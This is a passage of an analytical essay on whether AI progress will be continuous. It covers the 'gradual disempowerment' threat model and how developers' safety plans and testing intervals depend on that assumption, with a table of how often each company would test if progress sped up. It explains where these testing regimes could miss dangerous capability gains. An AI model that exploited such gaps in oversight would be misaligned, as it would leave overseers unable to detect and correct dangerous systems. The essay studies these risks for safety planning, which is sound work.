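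So the prediction fails if adoption takes longer than the interval between useful AI and overwhelming AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption will be slow, and the interval is short in Christiano's fastest scenario. Either is enough to make the prediction fail.

A jump to superintelligence would also defeat it, because there would be no intermediate AI to adopt.

Kulveit writes that if AI progress is continuous, things will get weird before they get extremely weird, and that this probably includes politics, relations between countries and people's daily lives. Many gradualists overlook the consequence for politics. A plan that relies on two governments enforcing an agreement would need to work after AI had disrupted both countries' labour markets and armed forces.

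### How people could lose influence without any jump

Kulveit also warned that continuity could make some problems harder. Even if developers aligned individual human-level systems almost perfectly, people might still end up powerless, with no idea what was happening in the world. He and five co-authors developed this argument in full in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

The argument is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A government needs taxes from workers and the cooperation of soldiers and officials. A company needs employees and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people less. Voting and other formal means of control weaken, and so does the informal influence people have because they are needed. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since many have had little reason to listen to their citizens.

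Losses in one area also cause losses in others. Those who control AI-run businesses can use their wealth to influence politicians, who may then write rules that favour such businesses. AI that produces most news and entertainment can change what voters want. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if every AI system does what its owner asked.

Suppose taxes on labour supply 60% of a government's revenue, and this share falls by three percentage points a year as AI replaces workers, reaching zero after 20 years. No single year looks like an emergency, and each year's change probably saves somebody money. Safety tests wouldn't detect the problem, because they check individual models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour.

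This prediction depends on AI becoming good enough to replace most people and on institutions adopting it widely. If hospitals, courts and ministries take decades to adopt it, people have more time to change their laws. The prediction doesn't depend on a jump, although a jump might cause a sudden takeover before the slow process had gone very far.

One objection is that governments look after many people they don't depend on economically, such as retired people who receive pensions. But retired people vote, and they live among workers who expect to retire. There has never been a large society in which nearly everyone was economically unnecessary, so history is a weak guide here in either direction.

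### Safety plans that assume continuity

Developers' safety plans are also predictions, because each implies that some method will still work on the next model. Google DeepMind's plan, described by Shah and colleagues, covers abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale and leaves more powerful systems for later. If its continuity assumption is false, one of those more powerful systems could be the next model. Shah and colleagues think that if AI went in one step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

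One part of the plan is to forecast when models will reach dangerous thresholds and prepare protections in time. This seems to require more than the plan assumes, because the forecast must predict calendar time and the assumption covers only how ability changes with inputs. If automated research makes the inputs grow ten times as fast, a protection that takes a year to build will arrive too late, even though ability is still exactly what was expected for those inputs.

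They respond by concentrating on methods that developers can quickly add to their existing training. They also expect AI to take on more of the safety work, which would keep preparation in step with progress if AI is about as good at safety research as at making AI more capable. If it is much worse at safety research, perhaps because nobody can easily check the results, preparation will fall behind as soon as progress speeds up.

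In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI said it used to see AGI as a discontinuous moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If AGI came as a jump, developers could only practice for it by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to deserve, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Because it now expects continuous progress, OpenAI thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and this is its main argument for releasing models in stages.

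If there is a jump, the old view was right and experience with released models will be of limited help. Even without a jump, the public learns from staged release only about the systems a company releases. Those lessons will come too late if the dangerous model is one the company uses internally to do research.

Rules about how often to test AI models also assume a limit on how much the models change between tests. The first versions of three companies' safety policies expressed this limit in effective compute, which Davidson's model also uses. OpenAI's 2023 policy called for tests after every twofold increase, Anthropic's 2023 policy after every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 policy after every sixfold increase. The table shows how often each company would test if effective compute grew tenfold a year, and if AI made it grow ten times as fast.

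| Company | Increase before a new test | Interval at the ordinary pace | Interval at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2-fold | 3.6 months | 11 days |
| Anthropic | 4-fold | 7.2 months | 22 days |
| Google DeepMind | 6-fold | 9.3 months | 28 days |

A rule of this kind adapts to faster progress if the company can finish each round of tests before the next is due. But it doesn't protect against a jump in ability relative to inputs. For example, a new way of using an existing model could add a dangerous ability without any more training.

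Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's first policies therefore also set testing intervals in months. Anthropic's required tests at least every three months, and Google DeepMind's called for them after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the training that follows a model's main run. A fixed interval can catch gains that a measure of compute misses, but it doesn't get shorter when progress accelerates. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy around published risk reports. Publishing these on a schedule raises the same problem, because each report describes the models that existed at the time of testing.

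Google DeepMind's first policy also called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model became dangerous. To size the buffer, a company has to estimate the most a model could improve before the next test. It can base that estimate on past gains only if the next gain won't be a jump.
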